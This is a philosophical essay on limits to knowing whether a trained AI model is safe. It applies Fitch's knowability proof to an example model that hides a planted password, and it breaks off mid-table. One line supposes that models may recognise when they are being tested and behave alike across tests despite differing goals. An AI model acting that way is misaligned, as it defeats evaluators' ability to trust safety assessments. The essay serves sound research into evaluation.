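# Limits in principle on knowing whether a trained AI model is safe

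## What it would mean to know that a model is safe

An AI model is safe, roughly, if using it does not lead to serious harm, such as help with building a weapon, a leak of private data, or action against the people who run it. Developers try to find out how safe their model is before they release it. Regulations and companies' own commitments already require such assessments, and Casper and Mindermann (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the results determine whether systems costing billions of dollars go into use.

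Even with unlimited time, skill and computing power, developers might be unable to learn every truth about their model's safety. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have all offered reasons to think that some of these truths are unknowable. Their reasons differ in strength and apply to different claims about a model, so the terms need to be defined carefully.

### What a trained model is

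Most leading models today are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes how an algorithm adjusts these parameters during training to improve the network's performance when it makes mistakes. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. A trained model is one particular version of the network, with its parameters fixed when training stops. If the developers train it further, they have a different model, and what they found out about the old one may no longer hold.

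A language model takes a prompt, which is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and produces more text. The software usually picks each next token with some randomness, but developers can switch that off, and then the parameters and the prompt together determine the output.

So in one sense the developers have complete information about the model, because they can compute its answer to any prompt they try. But they lack a general view of its answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reported an advance in reading a model's computations. It says that a model learns its own strategies in training, that these are contained in the billions of computations behind every word, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". A year later, *International AI Safety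 Report 2026* still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

A model's parameters determine every answer it gives without showing what those answers have in common. Similarly, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine which games are possible, yet nobody has worked out from them whether White can force a win. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) distinguishes the micro-level, which consists of the parameters and the raw input, from the macro-level, which is the behaviour that an outside observer can describe in ordinary human terms. People care about safety at the macro-level, but what developers have in front of them is at the micro-level.

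### Robustness, alignment, and ways of checking

A safety property is any fact about a model's behaviour or dispositions that bears on whether it causes harm. The two most often discussed are robustness and alignment, which are easy to confuse.

A behaviour is robust if it persists when the input or the conditions change in specified ways. In the standard example of a failure of robustness, which Hornischer also uses, an image classifier recognises a stop sign until someone puts a small sticker on it, and then classifies it as a speed limit sign. He distinguishes local from global robustness. A model is locally robust on one input if it behaves the same way on every relevantly similar input. It is globally robust in a behaviour if it is locally robust on every allowed input where it shows that behaviour. Both definitions need a standard for "relevantly similar", which might be a small difference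 in pixel values for images or sameness of meaning for prompts.

Alignment is agreement between what a model is disposed to pursue and a stated target, such as its developers' intentions. The target has to be stated because developers, users and society may want different things, and a model can be aligned with one of them but not another. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a propensity of the model, whereas Casper and Mindermann use the word for the work of making a model meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that the emphasis currently tends to be on behaviour. The difference between disposition and behaviour greatly affects what anyone can know about alignment, because behaviour can be observed while a disposition has to be inferred.

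A model can have either property without the other. A model that flatters its users however they phrase their questions is robust in its flattery, but misaligned if its developers wanted candour. A model disposed to pursue exactly what its developers wanted may still go wrong because of a sticker or an odd phrase in its input.

How would anyone check? Evaluation means gathering evidence about a model by running tests on it or inspecting it. Verification means establishing a property by a proof, or by an exhaustive check, over a stated domain. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, illustrates the difference with a sorting algorithm. Programmers do not accept such an algorithm because it has sorted many lists correctly. They accept it because they can prove that it puts every admissible list in order. (Some authors use "verification"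 more loosely; for Casper and Mindermann it covers any qualitative or quantitative justification for thinking that a system meets its specification.)

The evaluator's access to the model also matters. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the parameters and the internal activity that a prompt sets off, and can alter them to see what changes. The term "black box" is also used in a different sense. Fortune (2025) called language models black boxes because even the researchers who build them cannot tell how they arrive at a given response. Those researchers have complete white-box access and can look at every number inside the model, but they do not understand the numbers.

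### A model with a secret

Most of what follows uses one example. A model has learned a password that somebody placed in its training data, and the claim is that it does not reveal the password on any prompt of 1,000 tokens. The example assumes that the model generates answers without randomness, that answers have a maximum length, and that "reveals" means the password appears verbatim in the answer.

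How many prompts does the claim cover? If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each of the 1,000 positions can hold any of them, which makes

100,000^1000 = (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

different prompts. Most are gibberish, but the claim covers gibberish as well, and an attacker is free to type it. A machine that tried a billion prompts a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^25.

This is a universal safety claim, a claim that no input in a stated domain leads to a violation. Let D be the set of prompts and L(x) the statement "the answer to prompt x contains the password". The claim is that L(x) is false for every x in D, so a single prompt for which L(x) is true refutes it. A clean answer rules out a leak only for the prompt tested, and even a million clean answers leave almost all of D untested. Refutations of such claims are common in practice. Casper and Mindermann cite a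 competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Any one of those exploits refutes the claim that the guardrail it defeated always holds.

A proof can cover every prompt in D at once, so the size of D alone doesn't prevent anyone from establishing the claim. Suppose the developers add a filter that deletes the password from every answer before a user sees it. If the filter's code is correct, they can prove, without trying a single prompt, that no answer shown to a user contains the password. The proof applies to the whole system, meaning the model together with the software around it, so they have learnt nothing about the model itself. Nor have they shown that the system won't spell the password backwards or translate it into French, because the specification mentioned only the exact string. Engineers use "verification"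 for checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking whether meeting the specification gives people what they need.

Without a filter, running every prompt in D and reading the answers would still settle the matter. The list and each answer are finite, so the procedure would end, but no one will ever carry it out. A property is unknowable in principle if no method could reveal it, and unknowable in practice if methods exist but none is feasible. The password claim is unknowable only in practice, because brute force would settle it.

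The literature on AI safety does not always distinguish limits in principle from limits on computing resources. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) groups together, as computational limits, problems that no algorithm can solve in general and problems that algorithms can solve but whose computing requirements may explode. Agarwal opens by asking whether we could "even in principle" know that a system is aligned, and later grants that deployed language models fall outside the strict undecidability result because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The result she applies to them instead concerns running time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), also a preprint, is more careful, stating that safety is decidable for a fixed finite structure but intractable in the worst case. Another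 preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), does argue for a limit in principle, one meant to hold however much computing power the verifier has. The distinction matters in practice because faster computers and better algorithms can push back a limit on computing resources but not a limit in principle.

### Knowing, and being able to know

Philosophers use "know" more strictly than most people do in conversation. They hold that a person can know something only if it is true. If a developer was sure that the model kept its password but was wrong, the developer never knew it, however good the evidence looked at the time.

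Truth isn't enough either, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. Hornischer recalls Bertrand Russell's example of a person who reads the correct time off a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Their belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because looking a minute sooner would have produced a false belief by the same method. (Philosophers call the missing ingredient "safety", in a sense unrelated to harm.) Something similar could easily happen in a laboratory. Developers might run ten thousand prompts and search the logs for the password, unaware that a bug in the logging software removes it before anything reaches the file. If the model in fact never reveals the password, the clean logs give the developers a true belief but not knowledge, because the logs would be just as clean for a model that leaked it on every prompt.

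On the usual view, knowledge does not require certainty or mathematical proof. People know where they were born, for example, without having a mathematical proof of it. Agarwal asks for certification "with the force of a mathematical guarantee", which is a higher standard, so showing that no one can have such a guarantee does not settle whether anyone can know that a model is safe.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the model is safe, that the developers know it is safe, and that they could know it. The model can be safe without the developers knowing it, as the faulty logs show. It can also be true that they could know it when they don't. Suppose nobody ever runs a particular prompt in D, and the model in fact keeps the password on that prompt. Unless somebody works that out another way, nobody ever knows it, though anyone with the model could have found out in a minute by running the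 prompt. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (2023), a paper in formal logic, states as a general theorem that every unknowable truth is an unknown truth, and that the converse fails.

### The knowability principle

Logicians have a compact notation for this. Let p stand for any statement. Kp means that it is known that p, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) spells out K as known "by someone at some time". That is a generous reading. A stranger who works out the truth about the model fifty years from now counts. The diamond, ◇, means "it is possible that". If p is the statement that the model never reveals its password on a prompt in D, the three claims become:

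- p (the model is safe in this respect)
- Kp (someone at some time knows that it is)
- ◇Kp (it is possible that someone at some time knows that it is)

If p is known (Kp), then p is true, because only truths can be known. Kp also implies that p could be known (◇Kp), because whatever is the case is possible. But ◇Kp does not in general imply p, because a false statement might have been true and known. For example, a model that has harmed someone might have harmed nobody, and people might then have known that it had harmed nobody.

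The knowability principle links truth to possible knowledge. In symbols it is

∀p (p → ◇Kp)

where ∀p means "for every statement p" and the arrow means "if … then". For present purposes p ranges over statements about the safety properties of one trained model. In words: whatever is true about the model's safety, it is possible for someone, at some time, to know it.

In philosophy the principle normally covers all truths, and it belongs to theories that tie truth to what people could verify. Applied to a neural network it looks more modest, because the parameters are all on a disk and it seems that enough effort would reveal anything true about them. Whether the principle holds depends on how much effort ◇ allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea of knowability elusive and places it somewhere between what God would know and what humans actually know. If ◇ allows unlimited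 computing, the exhaustive run through 10^5000 prompts counts as a way of knowing the password claim. If it allows only what people could do with the matter and time available to them, the claim is knowable only if there is a shorter route. An argument against the principle is stronger if it works even when ◇ allows more, because it then rules out more ways of knowing.

Because the principle covers every truth, a single unknowable truth about the model would refute it, even one of no interest to anyone responsible for the model. The principle could therefore fail even if developers could learn everything they care about, and it could hold even if the truths that matter most took too many resources to discover. Philosophers have not settled whether all truths are knowable, and *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) still defends the thesis that they are.

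Five possible sources of limitation bear on the principle, or on what developers can know in practice:

- In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, a proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 leads from the existence of a truth that nobody ever knows to the existence of a truth that nobody could know.
- Hornischer's theorem of 2026 carries the same reasoning over to robustness, where four properties that one would want of trustworthy behaviour turn out to be compatible only if that behaviour is trivial.
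- Algorithms have limits of their own, since some questions about programs have no general method of solution and others have only methods that may take impossibly long.
- Testers can only ever run finitely many tests, and the input on which a model fails may not be among them.
- Models with different goals can behave alike in every test, all the more so if they can recognise that they are being tested.

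## The proof that some truths cannot be known

The limit from epistemic logic dates from 1945, when the American logician Frederic Fitch received an anonymous referee's report on his paper about the definition of value. The report contained a short proof that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. Fitch published the proof in 1963 and credited the referee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody discovered until 2005 that the referee was Alonzo Church, one of the founders of the theory of computation.

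Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in the result. He wanted to define something as valuable to you, roughly, if there is some truth such that you would want the thing if you knew that truth. If nobody could know the truth, "if you knew that truth" describes an impossible situation, so Fitch limited his definition to knowable truths. W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered the proof in 1976, and philosophers began to use it against verificationism, the view that every meaningful statement can be verified.

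### The proof line by line

The proof needs four more symbols: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∃q means "there is a statement q such that", and □ means "necessarily". It also relies on two assumptions about knowledge and two about possibility:

- Distribution: anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. In symbols, K(p ∧ q) → (Kp ∧ Kq).
- Factivity: what people know is true. In symbols, Kp → p.
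- Necessitation: anything provable from the rules of the logic alone is necessarily true.
- Anything that is necessarily false is impossible. In symbols, □¬p → ¬◇p.

Now assume that the knowability principle is true and that people are not omniscient, so at least one truth is never known. Let p be such a truth.

1. ∀q (q → ◇Kq). This is the knowability principle: for every truth, it is possible that someone at some time knows it. (The variable is now q because p stands for one particular truth.)
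2. p ∧ ¬Kp. The statement p is true and nobody ever knows it.
3. (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 1 covers every statement, so it covers the whole of line 2. If "p and nobody ever knows p" is true, then someone could know it.
4. ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 2 is true, so someone could know it.

The next six lines show that line 4 is false. They use neither line 1 nor line 2.

5. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Suppose, to see what follows, that someone does know "p and nobody ever knows p".
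6. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. By distribution, that person knows p and also knows that nobody ever knows p.
7. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. By factivity, the second thing they know is true, so nobody ever knows p. But they know p themselves, which is a contradiction.
8. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The supposition on line 5 was therefore false, and nobody knows "p and nobody ever knows p".
9. □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 8 depends only on the logic of knowledge, so by necessitation it is true in every possible situation.
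10. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). It is therefore impossible for anyone to know "p and nobody ever knows p".

Line 10 contradicts line 4, so lines 1 and 2 can't both be true. Anyone who wants to keep the knowability principle has to deny that any truth stays unknown:

11. ¬∃q (q ∧ ¬Kq). There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
12. ∀q (q → Kq). Somebody at some time knows every truth.

So if all truths are knowable, all truths are known. Hardly anyone believes that all truths are known, so most philosophers reject the unrestricted principle that all truths are knowable. The proof shows that if p is a truth nobody ever knows, then "p is true and nobody ever knows it" is a truth nobody could know. Philosophers call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who noticed how odd it is to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

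The proof holds however much ◇ allows. Line 10 follows from the logic of knowledge alone, so unlimited time and computing power would not help anyone know a Moore sentence. If an investigator knew everything, no Moore sentence would be true.

The proof needs at least one truth that stays unknown. Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* gives the example of the number of molecules in a given person's thumbnail, which nobody will ever count. Likewise, nobody will ever read more than a small fraction of the answers that the password model would give to the prompts in D. *The Reach of Ignorance* (Rescher, 2009) gives a more systematic argument. Suppose Ann never learns one fact and Bob never learns another. Then neither of them knows the conjunction of the two facts. Adding a fact that each other person never learns produces a conjunction that nobody knows. *Necessary limits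 to knowledge* (Routley, 2010) goes further and argues that some ignorance is unavoidable however the world turns out.

### Versions with weaker assumptions

The proof is so short that readers may suspect one of its assumptions is illegitimate. Robert Nozick, for example, rejected distribution, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago with versions of the proof that do not need it.

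One such version replaces knowledge with something slightly weaker. A truth is "covered" if someone knows it or knows a conjunction that includes it. If "p and q" is covered, then so is p, because a part of a part is still a part. Only truths are covered, because every part of a true conjunction is true. And if every truth is knowable, every truth could be covered. The same proof then works with "covered" in place of "known", and it concludes that every truth is covered. This is hardly more believable than omniscience, because for every prompt in D, somebody would have to know the model's answer or a longer statement that includes it.

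Dropping factivity matters more to AI developers, who often have good evidence about their model without being certain. J. L. Mackie, Dorothy Edgington and others have stated versions of the paradox in which K means "someone rationally believes". *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* notes that these versions can replace factivity with a principle about belief. Suppose a developer rationally believes "p, and nobody ever rationally believes p". Then she rationally believes p. If rational people are aware of what they rationally believe, she also believes that she rationally believes p. But she believes that nobody does, so her beliefs contradict each other and cannot all be rational, as we supposed. The argument does not require p to be true, so lowering the standard from knowledge to well-supported belief does not remove the limit.

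The step from line 8 to line 9 can also fail, because it assumes that factivity holds in every possible situation as well as the actual one. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) demonstrates that if factivity is guaranteed only in the actual situation, omniscience no longer follows, even from the much stronger principle that every statement could be known. But then in some possible situations people "know" things that are false, which is hard to reconcile with what the word means.

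Some logicians object to the last step instead. Line 11 leads to line 12 only if a double negation cancels out, so that "it is not the case that nobody ever knows p" amounts to "somebody at some time knows p". Intuitionistic logic, which ties the truth of a statement to having a proof of it, does not allow this in general. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) treats the paradox as a pseudo-problem that arises only from a classical standpoint. But intuitionists who accept the knowability principle are still committed to line 11. They can't say of any particular truth that it stays unknown, although they can deny without contradiction that every truth is known. This would be an uncomfortable position for a developer who can test only a small fraction of 10^5000 prompts and expects the other results to stay unknown.

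### A paradox or only a counterexample

Philosophers still disagree about whether the proof is flawed and, if so, where. Williamson thinks that it is sound and does not deserve to be called a paradox. In a passage that Raleigh quotes, he writes that the existence of unknowable truths is "an affront to various philosophical theories, but not to common sense". He calls it an embarrassment that some philosophers committed themselves to the view that all truths are knowable and overlooked a simple counterexample.

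Jonathan Kvanvig sees a deeper problem, as do Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno. "All truths are knowable" sounds moderate, while "all truths are known" sounds absurd. Yet the proof shows that the first claim implies the second, and the second trivially implies the first, since whatever people know, they could know. If the two claims are equivalent, someone who holds only the moderate view cannot state it as a separate thesis. That is troubling even for people who think the moderate view is false.

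In *Unknowable Truths*, Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) restate Church's argument and some of its successors in the logic that Church published in 1940. They find the arguments "less than decisive".

Williamson's reading seems more useful for the safety of a trained model. Nobody's engineering depends on the thesis that all truths are knowable, so a counterexample is not a problem until someone identifies the unknowable truth and shows that it matters. But something like Kvanvig's worry does arise in practice. A company might reasonably want to claim that anything about its model's safety could be found out, without claiming that everything will be. If "anything" includes Moore sentences, the first claim implies the second.

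### An undiscovered flaw

The proof applies to a flaw in a model by simple substitution. This application is an analysis of the password example, not a published result.

Let p be "x₀ makes the model reveal the password", where x₀ is a prompt in D, and let K mean "the developers know at some time". Suppose that p is true and that the developers never find out. The Moore sentence is then "x₀ makes the model reveal the password, and the developers never know that it does". By the knowability principle, the developers could know that this sentence is true. But they would then have to know that x₀ makes the model reveal the password, which would make the second half of the sentence false. So they could not know it, and the principle fails for this truth about the model and its developers.

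The developers could learn of the flaw by running x₀. This is possible because, as the preprint *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) states, a finite stretch of a run is enough to refute a safety property. The developers could also know the other half of the Moore sentence on its own. If they erased every copy of the model without trying x₀, they could know that they would never learn whether the model leaks on x₀.

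They can't know both that x₀ makes the model leak and that they don't know it does. If they ran x₀, they would see the leak, and the second claim would then be false. After running it on Wednesday, they could know that x₀ makes the model leak and that they had not known this on Tuesday. The only combination they can never know, even later, is that x₀ makes the model leak and that they never find out.

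Because K is now limited to the developers, other people can know what the developers can't. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* illustrates this with the sentence "it is raining but Ann does not know it", which is unknowable for Ann but not for Bob, who may be aware of her ignorance. Similarly, an attacker who found x₀, kept it secret and outlived the company could know that the prompt leaked and that the developers never knew. If K covers everybody, as it did in the original proof, the attacker's discovery makes the Moore sentence false as well.

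Suppose an outsider writes to the developers, "Prompt x₀ makes your model leak, and you don't know it." The sentence is true when she writes it, but its second half becomes false once the developers have read it and run the prompt. Logicians call such sentences self-refuting because announcing them makes them false.

The closest published analogue seems to be in finance. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), a preprint on quantitative risk management, treats "p, and the institution does not know p" as a useful diagnostic for an audit, but unstable if the institution itself has to know it. An external auditor can record the sentence as a finding, but it becomes false if the institution adds it to its own list of known risks.

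### What the class of safety properties must contain

Whether Fitch's argument limits what we can know about a model's safety depends on which truths count as truths about safety. Hornischer points out that "all truths" in the argument means all truths within some set of sentences, and he specifies that set when he adapts the argument to robustness. The set can also be specified when the argument is about knowledge.

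Let S be a class of statements about a model, and restrict the knowability principle to the truths in S. The proof still works through line 2. Line 3 substitutes "p ∧ ¬Kp" for q, and the proof fails there unless "p ∧ ¬Kp" also belongs to S. The proof therefore needs a closure condition: whenever S contains p, it also contains "p and nobody ever knows p". To refute the restricted principle, this only has to hold for one truth in S that stays unknown.

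It fails for the class of facts about the model's outputs. Let O contain every statement of the form "the answer to prompt x contains the text w", for each x in D and each text w up to the maximum length of an answer, and everything that can be built from these with "and", "or" and "not". The claim that the model never reveals its password on any prompt in D belongs to O. Suppose the model has exactly the same parameters in two possible histories, but the developers run x₀ in only one of them. Every statement in O has the same truth value in both histories, because the outputs are the same. The Moore sentence about x₀ is true in only one, so neither it nor anything equivalent to it is in O.

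If ◇ allows unlimited computing, the exhaustive run through D makes every truth in O knowable, but people will never know most of them. So for O, "all truths are knowable" is true and "all truths are known" is false, which agrees with the common-sense view that a truth can be knowable without being known.

Adding some statements about knowledge to the class isn't enough to restart the proof. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* contains a small model that shows this, and it translates easily into the password example. There are three courses of events:

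- In the actual one, x₀ makes the model leak and the developers never find out.
- In the second, it makes the model leak and they know that it does.
- In the third, training went differently, x₀ is harmless, and they know that it is.

The class contains "x₀ leaks", "the developers never know that x₀ leaks", and the negations of both. The first two statements are true in the actual course of events. In the second course of events the developers know that x₀ leaks, and in the third they know the other statement, so both are knowable. The class excludes their conjunction, which is unknowable because it is true only in the actual course of events, where the developers don't know it. Every truth in the class is therefore knowable, although not all of them are known.

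This escape is weak. A list of safety properties that included "x₀ leaks" and "the developers never know that x₀ leaks" as separate items, but not their conjunction, would look arbitrary without some further reason. Philosophers have proposed reasons, which lead to restricted versions of the knowability principle. The more natural question is whether facts about the developers' ignorance belong on the list at all.

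### Is an undiscovered flaw a safety property?

A safety property must bear on harm, and the statement "x₀ makes the model leak, and the developers never know it" certainly does. Developers can block a leak they know about, but if they never find it, anyone who happens to enter the prompt x₀ can trigger it.

This statement combines a fact about the model with a fact about what a particular group of people know. Suppose the developers give an exact copy of the model to a second company, whose testers run x₀ and discover the leak. The two copies have the same parameters and give the same answers to every prompt, but only the second company knows about the leak. If safety properties are facts about the model alone, only the first part of the statement counts as a safety property. The closure condition then fails, and the proof does not show that any safety property of the model is unknowable.

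An assessor who examines a whole deployment, including the staff who monitor and repair the model, has good reason to care whether flaws go unnoticed, and so might object that this definition is too narrow. If the assessor's class of safety properties includes truths about what the staff know, and allows them to be combined with truths about the model, the closure condition holds and the staff cannot know some of the truths in the class. But these unknowable truths are all about flaws going undetected, and the staff could still find the flaws themselves.

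### Knowing that there are unknown flaws

Whether developers can know that "the model has a flaw that its developers never find" depends on what the sentence means. They can know it if it means only that there is some such flaw, but not if it is about one particular flaw, as in the case of x₀.

For example, suppose a script runs the model on a million random prompts from D. It deletes each prompt and answer and keeps only a count of the answers that contained the password. The final count is 3. The developers now know that at least one prompt in D makes the model leak, but not which one. If they then erase the model for good and nobody can rebuild it, they can also know that nobody will ever identify such a prompt.

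The difference lies in the order of the symbols. If L(x) means, as before, that the answer to prompt x contains the password, the developers are in the first of these situations and cannot be in the second:

- K∃x (L(x) ∧ ¬K L(x)): they know that there is a leaking prompt which they never know to be one.
- ∃x K(L(x) ∧ ¬K L(x)): there is a particular prompt of which they know that it leaks and that they never know it.

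The first is not a contradiction, because their knowledge doesn't single out any prompt. The second puts a Moore sentence inside K, which lines 5 to 8 rule out.

Rescher draws the same contrast between knowing that something has a feature and knowing of something that it has it. You can know that somebody is in the Library of Congress at the moment without knowing who. He also gives a case from public safety. A new speed limit saves lives, and everyone can know that it does, yet nobody can point to a person and know that the speed limit saved them. (There the obstacle is the untraceable detail of cause and effect, whereas with the Moore sentence it is logic.)

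Raleigh distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that developers could easily confuse. You are ignorant whether p if you know neither p nor its negation. You are ignorant of the fact that p if p is true and you don't know it. Developers can know that they are ignorant in the first way. If they have never run a prompt and have no other evidence about it, they can know that they don't know whether it makes the model leak. But they can't know that they are ignorant of the fact that a particular prompt makes the model leak, because they would have to know that it does. They can therefore draw up an accurate list of prompts whose safety is an open question, some of which may well make the model leak, but they can't list the leaks they haven't discovered.

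## Which truths about a model the proof leaves knowable

Fitch's proof produces one kind of unknowable truth, the Moore sentence, and doesn't show that other truths are unknowable. Philosophers who favor the knowability principle have tried to keep as much of it as they can. Some apply it to fewer statements, while others change the logic or the meaning of "knowable". They were defending theories of truth, but each reply also identifies facts about a model that the proof doesn't rule out knowing.

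### Keeping the principle for fewer statements

Neil Tennant proposes the smallest restriction on the principle that every truth is knowable. He calls a statement Cartesian if no contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows it, and he claims only that Cartesian truths are knowable. A Moore sentence isn't Cartesian, because supposing that someone knows it leads to a contradiction within two lines. Tennant's principle therefore doesn't apply to it, and the proof cannot start.

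Hand and Kvanvig complained that Tennant had no reason for this restriction except the threat of paradox, and Kvanvig, in *Restriction Strategies for Knowability*, treats the whole approach as a false hope. Tennant answered that the real disagreement is over the restricted principle. Everyone can accept that logic alone makes some truths unknowable, but it remains an open question whether a subject matter alone can do so. That seems the right question to ask about a trained model.

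Williamson has a more damaging objection. His own example concerns a fragment of Roman pottery, but it works just as well with a prompt. Suppose that x₀ makes the model leak and that nobody ever knows it does. Let n be the number of books on Williamson's desk at a particular moment, and consider two statements:

- x₀ leaks, and if anyone ever knows that it does, n is even.
- x₀ leaks, and if anyone ever knows that it does, n is odd.

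Both are true, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and nobody ever knows that x₀ leaks. Knowing either one doesn't seem to involve a contradiction, so by Tennant's principle both are knowable. Anyone who knew the statement about even numbers would know that x₀ leaks, and n would have to be even. Since someone could know it, n could be even. A particular number can't be even in one possible situation and odd in another, so n is even. The same reasoning applied to the other statement shows that n is odd.

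Tennant replied that one of the two statements is not Cartesian. If n is 13, for example, then knowing the statement about even numbers would imply that 13 is even. His reply works only if "13 is even" is false as a matter of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two men were still arguing about it in 2010.

Brogaard and Salerno derive Fitch's conclusion differently, using only Cartesian statements. They assume that only truths are knowable and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Suppose p is true but unknown. Since p is knowable, someone could know it, and could also know that they know it. So it is knowable that p is known, and since only truths are knowable, p is known, which contradicts the supposition. The assumption that only truths are knowable is weak, because a statement that is in fact false might have been true and known.

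None of this affects plain facts about the model's outputs. Somebody could know, without contradiction, that the model doesn't reveal its password on any prompt in D. If that claim is true, Tennant's principle makes it knowable. But the principle is a thesis about truth and provides no method for finding anything out, so evaluators who accept it still face 10^5000 prompts.

Michael Dummett restricted the principle more severely, to "basic" statements, and defined truth for compound statements step by step from their parts. "p and q" is true if p is true and q is true, and "everything is F" is true if each thing is F. A Moore sentence is compound, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Tennant objects that Dummett also excludes compound statements that people clearly can know, such as "x₀ leaks and x₁ leaks", which anyone can check by running both prompts.

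For a language model, the natural basic statements have the form "the answer to prompt x contains the text w". Each is knowable, because someone can run the prompt. The claim that no prompt in D leaks is true if each of its 10^5000 instances is true. Most evaluators can check any one instance, but Dummett's principle doesn't guarantee that they or anyone else could know them all together.

### Knowing about one situation from another

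Edgington applies the principle to every actual truth but changes what somebody has to be able to know. She separates the situation in which a person knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an onlooker at a card game, who can know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. With A for "actually", her principle is

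Ap → ◇KAp

If p is actually true, then in some possible situation somebody knows that p is true in the actual one. Moore sentences can satisfy this condition. Suppose the developers actually erase the model on Wednesday without running x₀. In another possible situation, everything is the same until Wednesday morning, when a tester runs x₀ and sees the password. She can know that if the developers had erased the model without running x₀, it would have been a leak that nobody ever found.

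Williamson asked how this tester could think about our situation at all, since her word "actually" refers to her own situation and no causal link connects it to ours. He also pointed out that if something is actually true, then it is necessarily true that it is actually true. Edgington's principle therefore covers only necessary truths, whereas people who hold that truths are knowable usually mean contingent ones as well.

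Edgington replied in 2010 by focusing on possible knowers who share the relevant causal history with the actual world. Schlöder has since tied this kind of knowability to possible courses of inquiry. The tester fits both descriptions. She and the actual developers have the same model with the same parameters up to Wednesday, so she can pick out our course of events as the one in which nobody ran x₀. This seems to answer Williamson's question about how she identifies it, even if the question has no answer for more distant possibilities.

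This doesn't help the actual developers, because the only people who could know about the missed leak are in an alternative course of events where somebody found it. But the same kind of knowledge is useful after a near miss, when investigators work out what would have gone unnoticed if one engineer had skipped one test.

### If nobody ever checks

Williamson suggested that anyone who wants to keep the knowability principle should adopt intuitionistic logic. In that logic, the proof stops at line 11, and intuitionists can still say without contradiction that not every truth is known.

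Percival found a problem that doesn't depend on there being an unknown truth. He needs only an undecided statement, one such that nobody ever knows it and nobody ever knows its negation. Even in intuitionistic logic, the knowability principle implies

∀p (¬Kp → ¬p)

On this principle, if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. Let p be "x₀ leaks", and suppose the developers erased the model before anyone found out whether x₀ leaks. Nobody ever knows that x₀ leaks, so it doesn't leak. But nobody ever knows that it doesn't leak either, so it is false that it doesn't leak. These conclusions contradict each other, so intuitionists who keep the principle have to deny that any statement stays undecided.

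Intuitionists can retreat once more and claim only that not every statement is decided. DeVidi and Solomon go further and argue that consequences such as "if nobody ever knows a statement, it is not true" are central to an epistemic theory of truth rather than a problem for it. But if that principle held for trained models, developers could make a prompt harmless by ensuring that nobody ever learned what it did. That is hard to believe, because a model's fixed parameters determine its answer to the prompt x₀ whether or not anyone asks for it.

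### One part at a time

Restall (2005), in *Not Every Truth Can Be Known*, accepts that some truths are unknowable but proposes that every truth is at least equivalent to a conjunction of truths that are each knowable. The Moore sentence about x₀ fits this proposal because the developers could know that x₀ leaks or know that they never find out, but not both.

Restall himself points out that this proposal is trivially true if some false statements are knowable. If p is any truth, however obscure, and x₁ is a second prompt, then "p, or x₁ leaks" and "p, or x₁ doesn't leak" are both true because p is. Both are also knowable. In one possible situation somebody knows that x₁ leaks, in another somebody knows that it doesn't, and each can infer the corresponding statement without knowing whether p is true. Together the two statements are equivalent to p, since x₁ can't both leak and not leak. So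 p counts as a conjunction of knowable truths, though nobody has come closer to knowing it. Restall can avoid this problem by insisting that only truths are knowable, but then his thesis is coherent only if the logic of possibility is quite weak.

It still helps to compare two claims about a model by their parts. The password claim is a conjunction of 10^5000 statements, and it is logically possible for one person to know all of them at once. The Moore sentence has only two parts, but the developers could never know both, however much time they had.

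### What happens when someone learns it

The word "knowable" is ambiguous. *Concepts of Knowability* (Heylen and Morales Carbonell, 2023) surveys accounts like Edgington's, accounts that define a knowable truth as one somebody has the capacity to know, and accounts that use dynamic epistemic logic. *Knowability and the capacity to know* defends the capacity account. Dynamic epistemic logic is the most helpful of these for evaluating models, because it describes how people's knowledge changes when they receive information. In this sense, a truth is knowable if somebody could receive information that would lead them to know it.

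Van Benthem (2004), in *What One May Come to Know*, applies this logic to Fitch's proof with a model of two worlds. A world is a way things might be for all the developers can tell, and they know a statement if it is true in every world they haven't ruled out. In world 1, the actual one, x₀ leaks, and in world 2 it doesn't. Someone they trust then truthfully tells them, "x₀ leaks, and you don't know it." They rule out every world in which this was false when she said it, which leaves only world 1.

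| | x₀ leaks | The developers know that x₀ leaks | "x₀ leaks, and the developers don't know it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, before | true | false | true |
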